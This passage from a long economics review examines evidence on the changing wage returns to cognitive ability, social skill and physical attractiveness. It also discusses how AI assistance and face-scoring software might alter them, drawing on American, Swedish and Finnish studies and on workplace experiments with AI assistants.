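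He then compared this cohort at ages 25 to 33 with Americans born between 1980 and 1984 at the same ages. The later survey didn't ask about clubs or sports, so he kept only the questions about being outgoing. In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes*, Kim and Kwon (2024) repeated the comparison for men aged 23 to 33, with somewhat different controls.

| Extra hourly pay per standard deviation | Born 1957–64 | Born 1980–84 |
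|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability, Deming | 20.3% | 15.1% |
| Cognitive ability, Kim and Kwon | 15.4% | 8.6% |
| Social skills, Deming | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Social skills, Kim and Kwon | 1.8% | 4.4% |

Both pairs of estimates move in the same direction, but the return to social skill rose from a low base. Cognitive ability still paid about four times as much as social skill in Deming's later cohort and about twice as much in Kim and Kwon's. The effect of social skill on full-time employment grew more than its effect on wages. One standard deviation more social skill raised the probability of full-time work by 0.7 percentage points in Deming's earlier cohort and by 3.0 points in the later one. Because the wage figures cover only people with full-time jobs, Deming thinks they probably understate how far the return to social skill rose.

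Deming also followed people who changed occupation, which removes the effect of any trait that stays fixed through life. In the earlier cohort, people who moved to an occupation 10 percentiles higher in its need for social skill got no raise on average, while in the later cohort they got about 2.1%. People who moved to a more mathematical occupation got a raise of about 1.7% in the earlier cohort and roughly half that in the later one.

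Employment moved the same way. The share of American jobs in occupations that need a lot of social skill grew by 11.8 percentage points between 1980 and 2012, while the share in occupations that need a lot of mathematics but little social skill fell by 3.3 points. A shortage of engineers and programmers probably doesn't explain that fall, because a shortage should have raised pay sharply. Real wages in the mathematical occupations with little social skill rose by only 5.9% over the 32 years, compared with about 26% in occupations that need both skills.

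### Whether social skill pays on its own

Social skill may not raise earnings much on its own. *The Increasing Complementarity between Cognitive and Social Skills* (Weinberger, 2014) compared the earnings of American men who finished high school in 1972 with those of men who finished in 1992, each measured seven years after graduation. Weinberger concluded that the growth in demand for cognitive skill over this period benefited only men who were also strong in social skill.

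The value of having two skills depends on whether a job uses them together. Suppose mathematical skill adds $4 an hour to a worker's output and social skill adds $3 (the numbers are invented). If a job uses only one skill at a time, a worker with both adds $4, the same as one with only mathematical skill. If he can use both at once, for example by explaining a calculation to a client, he might add $8. Weinberger calls the complementarity between the skills "increasing" when the premium for having both grows faster than the premium for either alone.

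She measured social skill by what students did at school. In the working paper of the same name, Weinberger (2010) found that men who had led clubs, performing-arts groups or student publications earned 5% more than their classmates in 1979 and 10% more in 1999. She limited the sample to white men because the kinds of students who joined each activity had changed more in other groups. The standard errors are 1.5 and 2.4 points, so the doubling is uncertain. If the two samples are independent, chance would produce a difference this large between the two years about 7% of the time.

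The trend was strongest among men who had scored well in mathematics and had also played sports or led activities. Among young men, nearly all the growth in skilled employment was in occupations that needed both mathematical and social skills. But Deming found that the share of jobs high in social skill and low in mathematics grew by 4.6 percentage points. His data also cover women and older workers, and his measure of a social job includes persuasion and noticing other people's reactions. Weinberger's measure covers directing and planning, so it probably misses many care and service jobs.

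Deming's estimates put social skill between the two possibilities. In his sample of all ages, one standard deviation of social skill added about 3.0% to the pay of someone one standard deviation below the average AFQT score, 4.9% for someone at the average, and about 6.8% for someone one standard deviation above it. The percentage rises with ability, which is a stronger link than his model implies. He found little sign of this link among the workers aged 25 to 33 whom he used to measure change over time. He attributes this partly to their age and partly to the measure of social skill, which leaves out clubs and sports.

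Kim and Kwon split the sample by education and found that the return to social skill grew mostly for college-educated men. The return to cognitive ability fell at every level of education. So social skill seems to have raised pay for most workers, but the increase in its return after the 1990s mainly helped people who had already gained from schooling.

### Why the return to cognitive ability fell

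Castex and Dechter (2014) used the same two American cohorts and also found that test scores were worth less in the 2000s than in the 1980s. Using data on jobs, Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016) found that employment in managerial, professional and technical occupations, which they call cognitive, grew slowly after 2000. They also found that highly skilled workers moved into less skilled jobs and displaced people with less education, according to *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026).

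Beaudry and colleagues attribute the decline to the end of an investment boom in information technology. They argue that demand for cognitive skill rose while firms needed many analysts and engineers to design systems and reorganise work around them, then fell as the technology matured and firms needed fewer of these workers.

Deming found that the slowdown in cognitive occupations was confined to science, engineering and computing jobs, which shrank by 0.12 percentage points as a share of the workforce between 2000 and 2012, after growing by 1.33 points over the previous two decades. The share of all other cognitive occupations grew by 2.87 points, faster than in the 1990s. Managers, teachers and nurses accounted for much of that growth, and an ageing population needs more nurses for reasons that have little to do with computers. But Deming reports that jobs needing social skill grew strongly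 even when he left out all management, health care and education jobs.

Another explanation he raises for weak demand is that computers had started to do skilled work. By the early 2010s, software was preparing tax returns and searching legal documents. If that is why the return to cognitive ability fell, the decline was an early case of what AI might do on a larger scale. The wage data can't distinguish this explanation from the end of an investment boom, since both would lower pay for analytical work after 2000.

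### Swedish enlistment records

Sweden's records track social and personal skills over time better than the American surveys do, because psychologists rated young men in interviews. Edin, Fredriksson, Nybom and Öckert (2022) linked these ratings and cognitive test scores to the pay of men aged 38 to 42 in each year from 1992 to 2013. They corrected for noise in both measures and, as a check, used brothers' scores in place of a man's own. Autor reproduces their results in his lecture.

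The return to noncognitive skill rose by 6 to 7 percentage points before levelling off in the 2000s. The return to cognitive skill fell from 2000 onwards. Among private-sector men with the same college attainment, the return to noncognitive skill roughly doubled over the period and ended above the return to cognitive skill. When Edin and colleagues extended the data to 2017, the noncognitive return stayed flat and the cognitive return continued to fall.

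Pay inequality grew over the same years. Edin and colleagues attribute 39% of the rise in the ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile wages from 1995 to 2012 to the growing return to noncognitive skill. The change in the return to cognitive skill alone would have narrowed the gap.

The results vary by occupation. The return to cognitive skill fell by 2.5 percentage points in the most abstract occupations, those heavy in analysis and judgement, relative to the least abstract. It rose by 5 points in the most automatable occupations relative to the least automatable. This rise may be because the people left in automatable jobs spend more of their time on difficult cases, as American accounting clerks did. Edin and colleagues warn that the mix of men in each occupation also changed, so these figures are less certain than the national ones.

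### Objections to the trends

The weakest part of the American evidence is the measure of social skill. The older cohort described how shy or outgoing they were, partly from memory of early childhood. The younger cohort rated themselves on two items from a personality questionnaire. If the later questions measured social skill more accurately, the estimated return would rise even if the true return stayed the same. Suppose one standard deviation of real social skill was worth 5% in wages in both periods. If the older measure had a correlation of 0.4 with social skill and the newer one 0.74, the estimates would be 2.0% and 3.7%, the same as Deming's. A gap in accuracy that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the increase.

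The older cohort answered the newer questions in 2014, and Kim and Kwon used those answers to build an alternative measure. This measure uses the same wording for both cohorts, but the older respondents were by then around 50 or older, and a successful career may have made some of them more outgoing. The Swedish interview ratings avoid both problems because psychologists made them before most men's careers began.

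Cognitive scores are easier to compare. The AFQT changed format between the two cohorts, and the cohorts took it at different ages, but economists have built a conversion that adjusts for both. Small errors in the conversion could not explain the fall in the return to cognitive ability, which was a quarter in one study and more than 40% in the other.

Short work histories are a more serious problem for the American results. Employers learn how able someone is by watching them work, so ability may affect pay more as a career goes on. The men in Kim and Kwon's later cohort averaged 6.8 years of potential experience, compared with 9.6 in the earlier one. Some of the fall could therefore come from observing the later cohort when they were less far into their careers, although Kim and Kwon control for experience. The Swedish men were about 40, and their return to cognitive skill fell too. Edin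 and colleagues found similar trends at other ages.

The growing number of graduates is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the falling return to cognitive skill. If more people have degrees and demand stays the same, a degree should pay less, and so should the ability that helps people get one. In Sweden, the college wage premium (the extra pay graduates earn) fell by roughly ten percentage points between 2000 and 2013. When Edin and colleagues compared men with the same education, the fall in the return to cognitive skill disappeared. Their wage equations don't show whether the premium fell because there were more graduates or because employers wanted them less.

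The American fall in the return to cognitive ability does not depend on education in the same way. When Deming controlled for years of schooling, the fall between the cohorts grew from 5.2 to 6.1 percentage points. Test scores lost value even among Americans with the same amount of schooling, so a surplus of graduates is at best part of the explanation.

The supply of a skill can also respond to how well it pays. Hermo, Päällysaho, Seim and Shapiro (2022), also in Autor's lecture, found that among Swedish men born between 1962 and 1975, logical reasoning scores rose from cohort to cohort while vocabulary scores fell. Using a model, they attribute a significant part of this to pay, because reasoning became more valuable relative to vocabulary and families and schools invested accordingly. The model assumes that teaching one kind of skill did not become easier relative to the other, which is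 difficult to test. If they are right, "cognitive ability" covers skills whose pay can change by different amounts. A fall in its average return could reflect a collapse in pay for knowledge and a much smaller change in pay for reasoning.

### Personality and management

According to the study by Jokela and colleagues that Autor reproduces, Finnish men born in 1976 scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher in military records on sociability, self-confidence and leadership motivation than men born in 1962. They scored about 0.3 higher on dutifulness and deliberation. Each trait still predicted earnings at age 30 about as well in later cohorts as in earlier ones, with correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Because the supply of these traits had grown, the stable correlations suggest that Finnish employers' demand for outgoing and confident men had grown too.

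That inference doesn't fully follow, because the correlations compare men's rank on a trait with their rank in earnings and don't show how many euros separate the ranks. Izadi and Tuhkuri's later Finnish study estimated returns and found that they rose for extraversion but not for conscientiousness. The United States has no equally good series for diligence, because the older survey measured self-esteem and belief in one's control over events, while the newer one measured conscientiousness.

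Economists have only recently tried to measure management skill directly. Autor describes an experiment with 555 people at the University of Essex, in which three-person teams solved numerical, spatial and analytical problems. A team's overall score was its lowest score across the three types of problem, much as in Kremer's O-ring model. The experimenters randomly assigned each manager to four different teams, which let them separate the manager's effect from the luck of getting good workers.

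A manager one standard deviation better than average raised a team's performance by 0.22 standard deviations, after allowing for everyone's own ability at the problems. Among managers chosen by lottery, the best predictors of how well a manager did were a reasoning test and a test of economic decision-making, which involves assigning workers to the tasks that suit them. Extraversion and the ability to read emotions from photographs of people's eyes did not predict it. Teams did about 0.1 standard deviations worse when the people keenest to manage got the job than when managers were chosen by lottery. Among the keenest, extraverts did worse than the others.

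At a South American grocery chain, 225 store managers took the same tests, and researchers tracked sales as managers moved between stores from 2020 to 2022. A manager one standard deviation better raised annual sales by about 25%. As in the laboratory, the economic decision-making test predicted who was a good manager, but this time the reasoning test did not.

These results measure output, not pay, and contain no trend, so they can't show whether the return to management skill rose before 2022. They complicate the idea that the jobs AI leaves to people will reward charm. Good managers in the experiment kept their teams from wasting effort on problems that could no longer raise the score, motivated them, and put the right person on each problem. Motivation was the strongest of these in the data and looks social. The other two depend on tracking information, and software might do them well.

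There is contrary evidence on social skill within teams. Deming cites an experiment by Woolley and colleagues (2010) in which groups whose members read emotions well performed better, even after accounting for the members' intelligence. The Essex experiment used photographs of eyes from the same test of emotion reading. Woolley's groups may have needed every member to cooperate without instructions, while the Essex manager could assign the work. The value of reading people seems to depend on how a firm organises its teams.

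### From rule-following computers to AI

Deming's explanation for the growing importance of social skill relies on what computers could not do. Until the 2010s, most software needed a programmer to write down the rules, so people kept the work whose rules nobody could state. That work included reading a colleague's mood and much open-ended reasoning. Modern AI systems learn from examples, so they can do work whose rules nobody has written down. The old pattern, in which computers did routine tasks and raised the value of the remaining work, therefore gives little guidance on how far pay for reasoning will fall once machines reason too.

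The competing explanations for the decline in demand for cognitive skill after 2000 lead to different forecasts. If demand fell because firms had finished installing information technology, current AI investment should raise it again for some years, as firms pay people to rebuild their work around the new systems. If it fell because software had started doing skilled work, better AI should push it down further. Both could happen in turn, with a rise during installation that makes the later fall hard to foresee.

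Deming's model also allows AI to lower the return to social skill, the opposite of what people usually conclude from his estimates. Social skill pays in the model because coworkers are good at different things. If AI makes both event planners equally good at budgets and at dealing with suppliers, θ falls, they have less reason to swap work, and the return to social skill between colleagues falls too. If AI instead takes over the predictable tasks and leaves unusual ones at which people differ widely, both θ and the return rise. The model covers work between colleagues, and Deming suggests extending it to jobs such as teaching or consulting, where the worker and the customer produce the result together. A patient who wants a doctor to listen still pays for social skill, even if the doctor never consults a colleague.

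To look for early changes in what jobs require, Cantarella and colleagues matched 383 AI benchmarks to the abilities, skills and kinds of knowledge listed in O*NET, then followed the ratings for American occupations from 2011 to 2025. Within an occupation, the required proficiency rose for the capabilities most exposed to AI. More exposed occupations also came to require a narrower range of capabilities. The study uses wages only as a control, so it doesn't show how pay changed, and most of the period came before generative AI. The result is consistent with AI making jobs more specialised before it makes them easier.

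The older wage records are perhaps most useful as a baseline. The American cohorts in Kim and Kwon's comparison worked about 20 years apart on average, and the return to cognitive ability fell by 5 to 7 percentage points between them, or roughly a third of a point a year. At that pace, the return would change by about one point over a few years, which an ordinary wage survey could easily miss. In Sweden the decline was still under way in 2017, before generative AI reached the workplace. A decline in the return to cognitive ability after 2022 would therefore be evidence about AI only if it were faster than the earlier decline.

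## Studies of appearance and pay

Some commentators expect that if AI lowers the pay for reasoning, part of that pay will move to appearance and charm. The economist Tyler Cowen told a conference in New York in May 2026, "Charisma will matter more. How you look will matter more" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*). He argues that AI now cheaply supplies what lawyers, strategy consultants and finance partners spent decades learning, so people will earn more of their living by being physically present and good with others. He has already moved two-thirds of his time towards mentoring, public speaking and other work with people, and he writes less.

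In Chicago Booth's *Your Grandkids Will Live in a Charismocracy*, John Paul Rollert, who teaches behavioural science at the University of Chicago's business school, expects that in a century intelligence will be like physical strength, admired in contests but unnecessary for most work. He argues that people will still want to stand out and that machines can't take over the contest to be liked, so wit, beauty and charm will matter more to who gets ahead. He cites as an early sign a 2023 poll in which 57% of people born between 1997 and 2012 said they would become an influencer if they could.

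Both predictions concern status at least as much as wages, and neither includes an estimate. Rollert's poll could even imply that charm will pay less, if more people compete at being charming while demand for charm stays the same. Economists can test whether looks raise pay now, in which jobs, and why. The reason matters because AI could strengthen some causes of the beauty premium and weaken others.

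### The size of the premium

The best-known early estimates come from household surveys in which the interviewer also rated each respondent's looks. Hamermesh and Biddle (1994) found in *Beauty and the Labor Market* that plain people earned 5% to 10% less than comparable average-looking people, while good-looking people earned more, by a slightly smaller margin. The effect was at least as large for men as for women. Plain women were also less likely to be in the workforce, which a comparison of wages leaves out.

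Recent estimates are mostly smaller. Reinhard Schunck, Johanna Gereke and Emily Hellriegel used a German panel survey of more than 12,000 people and found that attractive people earned 2% to 5% more an hour, according to the University of Wuppertal's announcement *Attractiveness in the job pays off* (2025), which also gives the range as 2% to 3%. They ran 6,912 versions of the wage equation to check that the result did not depend on one choice of controls, and it held after controlling for education, experience, working hours and health. These checks can't correct for bias in the ratings. An interviewer may rate people as more attractive because they have good clothes and a nice flat, so higher pay could raise the rating.

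Nikhil Malik, Param Vir Singh and Kannan Srinivasan followed MBA graduates for 15 years in *When Does Beauty Pay?*. By the end, attractive graduates had a premium of 2.4%, or $2,508 a year. *New Study Unveils Career Impact of Attractiveness* (2025), a press release from the paper's publisher, INFORMS, gives a sample of more than 43,000 people. It also reports that attractive graduates were 52.4% more likely to hold prestigious positions, and that the premium was larger in management and consulting than in IT and engineering.

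The study measured both looks and success indirectly. Software scored one profile picture per person and morphed it to estimate how the person looked in other years. The researchers judged success using a ranking of job titles based on which jobs people left for which others. Someone whose career has gone well can afford a better photographer, so part of the link may come from career success improving the picture. The figures for the best-looking tenth are also hard to reconcile with the study's other figures. Their premium of 11%, worth $5,528 a year, implies a salary of about $50,000, while a premium of 2.4%, worth $2,508, implies about $104,500.

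*Beauty and Professional Success* (Bortnikova, Havranek and Irsova, 2024) pools 1,159 estimates from 67 studies. On average, people whose looks were one standard deviation better had 4.3% higher earnings or productivity. But researchers who find that good-looking people earn less may suspect a mistake and try another equation, while those who find a large positive effect publish it. In the pooled data, estimates just above zero are much more common than estimates just below it. One correction for this lowers the average to 2.9%, and some others bring it close to zero.

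Even 4.3% is only about the same as the return to social skills in the later American cohort, and half or less of the return to cognitive ability. Looks would have to become much more valuable before they replaced intelligence as a source of pay differences.

### Jobs with people and jobs with data

Cowen's prediction depends on looks paying more in work with people than in work with information. Stinebrickner, Stinebrickner and Sullivan (2018) tested this in *Beauty, Job Tasks, and Wages*, using graduates of Berea College, an American college for students from fairly poor families. Fifty people rated the attractiveness of each student's ID photograph. In annual surveys after graduation, the former students reported what they earned and how they divided their working time between people, information and objects. Earlier researchers had to infer this division from occupations, so they could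 not distinguish an accountant who spent her week with clients from one who never met any.

The table gives the results for the 324 women in the sample. Each figure is the approximate difference in hourly pay for a difference of one standard deviation.

| Main task in the job | Looks | College grades |
|---|---|---|
| High-skilled work with people | +9.7% | +9.0% |
| Low-skilled work with people | +9.3% | +3.4% |
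| High-skilled work with information | +1.1% | +6.4% |
| Low-skilled work with information | −3.9% | +2.3% |

Better-looking women earned more in jobs with people at both skill levels, while good grades raised pay mainly in skilled work. Good-looking women also tended to choose jobs with people. The sample for information jobs is small, so looks could still carry a premium of several per cent in the skilled ones. There is stronger evidence that the premium was larger in jobs with people than in information jobs, by about 10 percentage points with a standard error of 3.7. Stinebrickner and colleagues reached the same main conclusions for men, from a smaller sample.

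The finding comes from one college and covers roughly the first ten years of people's careers. The survey also couldn't distinguish meeting people face to face from talking to them on the telephone, which would have helped to show whether appearance itself raised pay.

The larger premiums that Malik and colleagues found in management and consulting fit this pattern, but Bortnikova and colleagues found little sign of it. Their average estimate was 4.9% in occupations where appearance should matter, such as sales and law, and 3.9% in others, and the gap was not systematic once they allowed for other differences between studies. Only sex work had a much larger premium. This is weak evidence against the Berea result, because most of the pooled studies had no data on tasks. They also put teachers and samples of the general population in the group where looks should not matter, although teachers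 face people all day.

Academic economics is a better counterexample. Hale, Regev and Rubinstein (2023) found in *Do Looks Matter for an Academic Career in Economics?* that appearance predicted both job placement and research output among PhD graduates of leading American departments. Economists do analytical work, but they also give talks, find co-authors and go to interviews, so looks could help them without improving their analysis.

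If the Berea pattern holds generally, AI could raise the average premium for looks just by moving workers into jobs that involve dealing with people. If looks raise pay by 9.5% per standard deviation in those jobs and not at all in others, increasing their share of employment from 60% to 70% would raise the average premium from 5.7% to about 6.7%. This gain is small compared with the fall of 5 to 7 points in the return to cognitive ability between the two American cohorts.

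Something like this shift has already happened, as Deming found that the share of jobs needing a lot of social skill grew by nearly 12 points between 1980 and 2012. By the same arithmetic, that growth should have added about one point to the premium. Bortnikova and colleagues saw no apparent trend when they ordered the studies by the age of their data. *Does it pay to be beautiful?*, a research review from IZA World of Labor, also reports a stable premium in Australian surveys from the 1980s and the 2000s. But a one-point rise would be hard to see among studies whose results range from −5% to 30%, so the evidence rules out only a large rise in the premium during the computer age.

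### Why good-looking people earn more

Employers may pay good-looking people more because they like having them around. Hamermesh and Biddle favoured this explanation because the effect of looks in their data was mostly independent of occupation. Employers with this taste should pay extra for looks in data entry as well as in sales, but the Berea employers did not. Stinebrickner and colleagues also cite a 1998 study of lawyers by Biddle and Hamermesh, in which the premium was no smaller for the self-employed, who have no boss to favour them. Evidence on chief executives fits the explanation better. IZA World of Labor describes research on large American banks in which chief executives with above-average looks received about 25% more total pay than those with below-average looks. The difference was in the pay that directors set at their discretion, not in base salaries.

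Customers, like employers, may prefer attractive workers. A waiter whose looks appeal to diners brings in more money, so his employer can pay him more even if the employer doesn't care about looks. Wage data can hardly separate this effect from skill at the job, since both raise sales. *The 'beauty bias' in the service industry is inconsistent and sometimes backfires* (Petrova, 2025) describes a synthesis of over 50 years of research in which customers rated attractive staff moderately higher, but the effect varied widely and was sometimes negative.

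*Now you see it, now you don't* (2015), a laboratory experiment, separated employers' taste for attractive workers from mistaken beliefs about how well those workers perform. It assigned 180 students as employers and 178 as workers. The employers saw the workers' photographs and short résumés, predicted how well each would do, and bid for them in an auction. The workers then did data entry, data analysis or bargaining. Those who bargained could see pictures of their opponents.

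When hiring for a bargaining task, employers bid 26.5% more for each standard deviation increase in a worker's looks, but they offered no such premium for the other tasks. Their predictions of performance explained the whole premium, because they expected better-looking people to bargain better. In fact, looks did not predict performance in any task. Employers saw everyone's results after the first round, and the premium disappeared in the next.

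Ordinary employers rarely get feedback this clear. The students also never met the people they hired, so the experiment could not detect a preference for pleasant company. It does suggest that AI could reduce the premium by making each worker's contribution easier to see, so that employers have less need to guess it from appearance.

Good looks may also raise pay by helping people develop useful traits. The economist Markus Mobius explains in Harvard Magazine's *Research on beauty's effect in the labor market by Mark Mobius* that teachers and classmates favour pretty children, who may become more confident and learn to negotiate better. If this were the main cause, controlling for those traits should shrink the premium. At Berea, graduates who rated their own communication skills in the top quarter earned about 9% more, but including such ratings changed the estimate for looks by only 0.1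 points. A comparison of Germany and Luxembourg that IZA World of Labor cites also found that looks affected wages more than self-esteem did. These results are not conclusive, because self-ratings are a crude measure of confidence.

Good-looking people might also be cleverer or healthier on average. Bortnikova and colleagues think cognitive ability is the main explanation. They found an average pay premium of 2.8% in studies that controlled for it, against 5.2% in those that didn't. After they also corrected for publication bias, and counted the two studies of online teaching alongside those with ability controls, the premium was −0.1%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

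That conclusion holds only if looks and ability are fairly closely correlated. If one standard deviation of ability adds 15% to pay, the correlation would have to be about 0.19 to produce a spurious premium of 2.9%. The Berea figures imply a correlation of about 0.13 between looks and college grades, and controlling for grades there lowered the estimated premium only from 7.8% to 7.1%. Bortnikova and colleagues themselves call the direct evidence inconclusive, and cite a large study of twins and siblings by Mitchem and colleagues (2015) that found no relationship between intelligence and facial attractiveness. Ability probably accounts for part of the premium but is less likely to account for all of it, because the studies in the pooled comparison differ in more than their controls.

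If ability fully explained the beauty premium, looks would raise pay only as a marker of intelligence. AI would then reduce the premium by lowering the return to intelligence, which is the opposite of what Cowen expects.

Experiments that change only the face rule out confidence and ability as explanations for differences in hiring. Juliane Kühn and Tobias Wolbring used deepfakes, videos in which AI replaces one face with another. The method keeps the voice, clothing, hairstyle and background the same, according to *Using Deepfakes for Experiments in the Social Sciences*, a page from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU). Attractive men had a consistent advantage in hiring, while attractive women had one only in jobs that people associate with women, according to FAU's *New publication in Research in Social Stratification and Mobility*. So faces affect hiring decisions directly, at least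 in an experiment.

In the German panel, attractive women in male-dominated occupations earned as large a premium as attractive women in other occupations. The apparent conflict with the previous result disappears if looks don't help a woman get hired as, say, an engineer but do help her afterwards. The panel covers only women who already have the job, so it doesn't measure any effect on hiring.

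Some of what raters call beauty comes from effort. IZA World of Labor reports that grooming accounts for about half of the beauty premium in pay for men and all of it for women. If so, people can acquire much of the trait, and more of them would compete for it if the premium rose, which would limit the increase.

### What happened when teaching moved online

When teaching moves online, teachers see students' faces less often or not at all, which gives researchers a rare chance to study how a technology changes the reward for looks. The reward here is a grade, which is only loosely comparable to a wage.

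*Student beauty and grades under in-person and remote teaching* (Mehic, 2022) compared the grades of 307 engineering students at Lund University in Sweden with a 74-person jury's ratings of their photographs. Before the pandemic, students rated one standard deviation more attractive got grades 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations higher in subjects such as business and economics, which involved seminars, presentations and group work. There was no clear effect in mathematics and physics, which teachers assessed almost entirely by written exam.

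Mehic compares students' grades before and after March 2020, when all teaching went online with the same courses and assignments. In subjects with more interaction, women's grades fell by about 0.06 standard deviations, relative to mathematics and physics, for each standard deviation increase in attractiveness. There was no such fall for attractive men. Mehic concludes that teachers had favoured good-looking women, and that attractiveness in men is associated with useful traits, such as persistence or social skill, which still helped them online.

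The evidence for this interpretation is weak. The equation that shows a fall for women also shows that they had almost no premium beforehand, so the move online may have created a penalty instead of removing a premium. Only two of the five year groups took classes online. Students' faces were also still sometimes visible, because students could leave their cameras on in class and had to use two cameras in exams.

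Hernández-Julián and Peters did a similar study at Metropolitan State University of Denver, comparing the same students in classroom and online courses. Hernández-Julián told NPR's *Pretty Girls Make Higher Grades* (2016) that their main question was whether the return to appearance would be smaller online. It nearly disappeared. At that stage, the best-looking women were getting higher grades in classrooms. In the published version, *Student Appearance and Academic Performance* (2017), women of above-average and below-average appearance both got lower classroom grades, so the size and even the direction of the classroom effect depended on how the researchers analyzed the data.

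Looks also affect how students rate their teachers. Times Higher Education's *Attractive female academics 'rated as better teachers'* (2020) describes an analysis of almost 3,000 evaluations at an American university. Attractive women got higher ratings than other women when they taught face to face, but not online. Attractive men did not get higher ratings than other men in either setting.

In all three studies, women's looks mattered less, or stopped helping, once faces were harder to see, though the results for men conflict. This suggests that how people communicate affects the premium for looks, and AI could make face-to-face contact rarer or more common. If a chatbot answers a bank's customers, fewer of them will see a clerk's face. If clients come to distrust polished emails because software can write them, they may insist on meeting their adviser in person, and her looks would then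 matter more.

### How AI could change the premium

No study has yet measured an effect of AI on the beauty premium. The pooled studies date from before March 2024, and most use data from well before generative AI. Forecasts therefore apply older findings to new conditions, some of which could raise the premium and others lower it.

More work with people would raise the premium by the roughly one point calculated above, or by more if buyers become choosier about whom they deal with. This could happen in management. *'Beauty bias' strongly shapes who we view as leaders* (Lawson, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 65 studies that found a surprisingly strong effect of attractiveness on who gets chosen to lead. Firms that choose leaders partly for their looks may pay for those looks without getting better management, much as the people keenest to manage in the Essex experiment were not the best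 managers. If AI reduces the number of analyst jobs but not management jobs, looks would influence entry to a larger share of the good jobs.

AI-generated images compete with people who earn money from how they look in pictures. A clothing brand that once paid a striking model more than an ordinary one can now generate any face it wants, so the price of a striking face in a photograph falls to the cost of the software, much as the steam excavator set the price of digging. Virtual influencers, computer-generated characters that promote products on social media, bring the same competition to influencing, the career that Rollert sees as a sign of the future. Human influencers keep an advantage only to the extent that followers care that a real person wore the clothes or took the trip.

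A few people could gain from the same technology. A famous person could license her likeness and appear in hundreds of advertisements without attending a shoot, while an equally attractive but unknown model lost work. The average premium in modelling might then fall while the highest incomes rose.

Editing software also makes photographs less informative. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter raises a plain applicant's rating from 3 to 4 out of 5 and an attractive applicant's from 4.5 to 4.8. The gap shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.8. Employers who know that applicants edit their pictures should give the pictures less weight, or wait until they meet the person. The premium would then shrink where employers use photographs to choose whom to interview, but persist where people meet. Live video may also become less informative, since an applicant could in principle use the deepfake technique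 that Kühn and Wolbring used on their test videos.

But people may not discount edited faces as much as they should. They tend to credit good-looking people with unrelated virtues, which psychologists call the attractiveness halo effect. Gulati (2025) assembled 924 images, with ratings of attractiveness, intelligence, trustworthiness and sociability, to measure how beauty filters change such judgements. If a filter makes an applicant look more intelligent, part of the pay premium for attractiveness becomes a reward for using filters, which cost almost nothing.

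Software that scores faces could make appearance matter more, because it can judge every applicant. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2026), Guenzel, Kogan, Niessner and Shue used AI to estimate five personality traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness, from the photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates. These "Photo Big 5" scores predicted graduates' pay, promotion, job changes and business school rank about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did. They correlated only weakly with test scores, so they added information that a test would miss.

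A photograph can predict pay without measuring personality, because it also records grooming, expression, age and the money spent on taking it, all of which can be associated with a good career. If employers already favour certain faces, that would produce the same correlation, since software trained to recognise a "conscientious" face could be recognising the kind of face that managers like to promote. An earlier draft, *AI personality extraction from faces* (2025), suggested that photographs may be harder to manipulate than questionnaires. That advantage will not last once applicants learn which pictures score well and edit theirs to match.

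Guenzel and colleagues warn that firms increasingly use such tools for screening and could discriminate against individuals based on group averages. Researchers have examined this software mostly for bias by gender, race and age. Both *Lookism* (2024) and *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (2025) argue that bias by looks deserves the same attention. If many employers buy the same scoring system, or use AI to conduct video interviews, one model's biases would apply across thousands of firms, and an applicant with a low score could not simply try a manager with different tastes. Laws or company rules that keep photographs out of screening would remove this source of a pay premium for looks, but looks would still affect colleagues and customers.

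## Experiments that give workers AI assistance

Suppose a firm gives an AI assistant to some of its workers, chosen by lottery. The difference in output between them and the other workers shows what the assistant adds. If the firm also knows how good each worker was beforehand, it can see whether the gap between weaker and stronger workers narrows, which researchers call skill compression. Most trials in 2023 found compression. Later results are more mixed, and one reason seems to be that the trials differed in how much participants had to decide for themselves.

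### The first results

The largest of the early studies, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), used data on 5,172 customer-support agents at a software firm that introduced an AI assistant in stages, so some agents had it while others were still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30% to 35%, while the best agents worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The assistant ran on a model older than GPT-4, since the first draft of the paper appeared in April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out.

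Noy and Zhang (2023) asked 444 college-educated professionals to write press releases and similar documents from their own line of work. A randomly chosen group could use an early version of ChatGPT. That group finished about 0.8 standard deviations faster, and graders who did not know who had used ChatGPT rated its work about 0.45 standard deviations better. ChatGPT also cut the initial inequality between the writers by about half. Choi and Schwarcz (2023) tested GPT-4 on law exams. With its help, students at the bottom of the class did much better, while students at the top did worse.

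The best-known trial took place at Boston Consulting Group, which hires about 1% of its applicants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first circulated in 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran the trial with 758 of the firm's consultants, using the April 2023 version of GPT-4. About half of the consultants did 18 tasks involved in launching a new shoe, from brainstorming ideas to drafting a press release. On a ten-point scale, the average quality score was 4.4 for consultants without AI, 5.7 for those with GPT-4, and 5.9 for those who also received a short introduction to prompting.

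Consultants who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier task improved by 43% with GPT-4, against 17% for the top half. These often-quoted figures exaggerate the difference because each compares a group's score with AI to its own earlier score without AI. Some people scored in the bottom half because they happened to do badly that time, and they would have done better on the next task anyway. The earlier score was a poor predictor, since a consultant who scored one point higher on it scored only about 0.17 points higher on the main task. The AI users' scores were also no closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.6 points, compared with 0.45 in the group without AI. GPT-4 clearly helped both halves, but the evidence that it narrowed the gap between them is weaker than the two percentages suggest.

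The researchers gave the other half of the consultants a business case designed to lead GPT-4 to the wrong answer. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the conclusion. About 84% of the consultants without AI recommended the right brand, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction to prompting. The AI users' recommendations still scored higher for coherence, so a client who judged them by how well they read would have preferred the less accurate group.

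### The "Revenge of the Normies"

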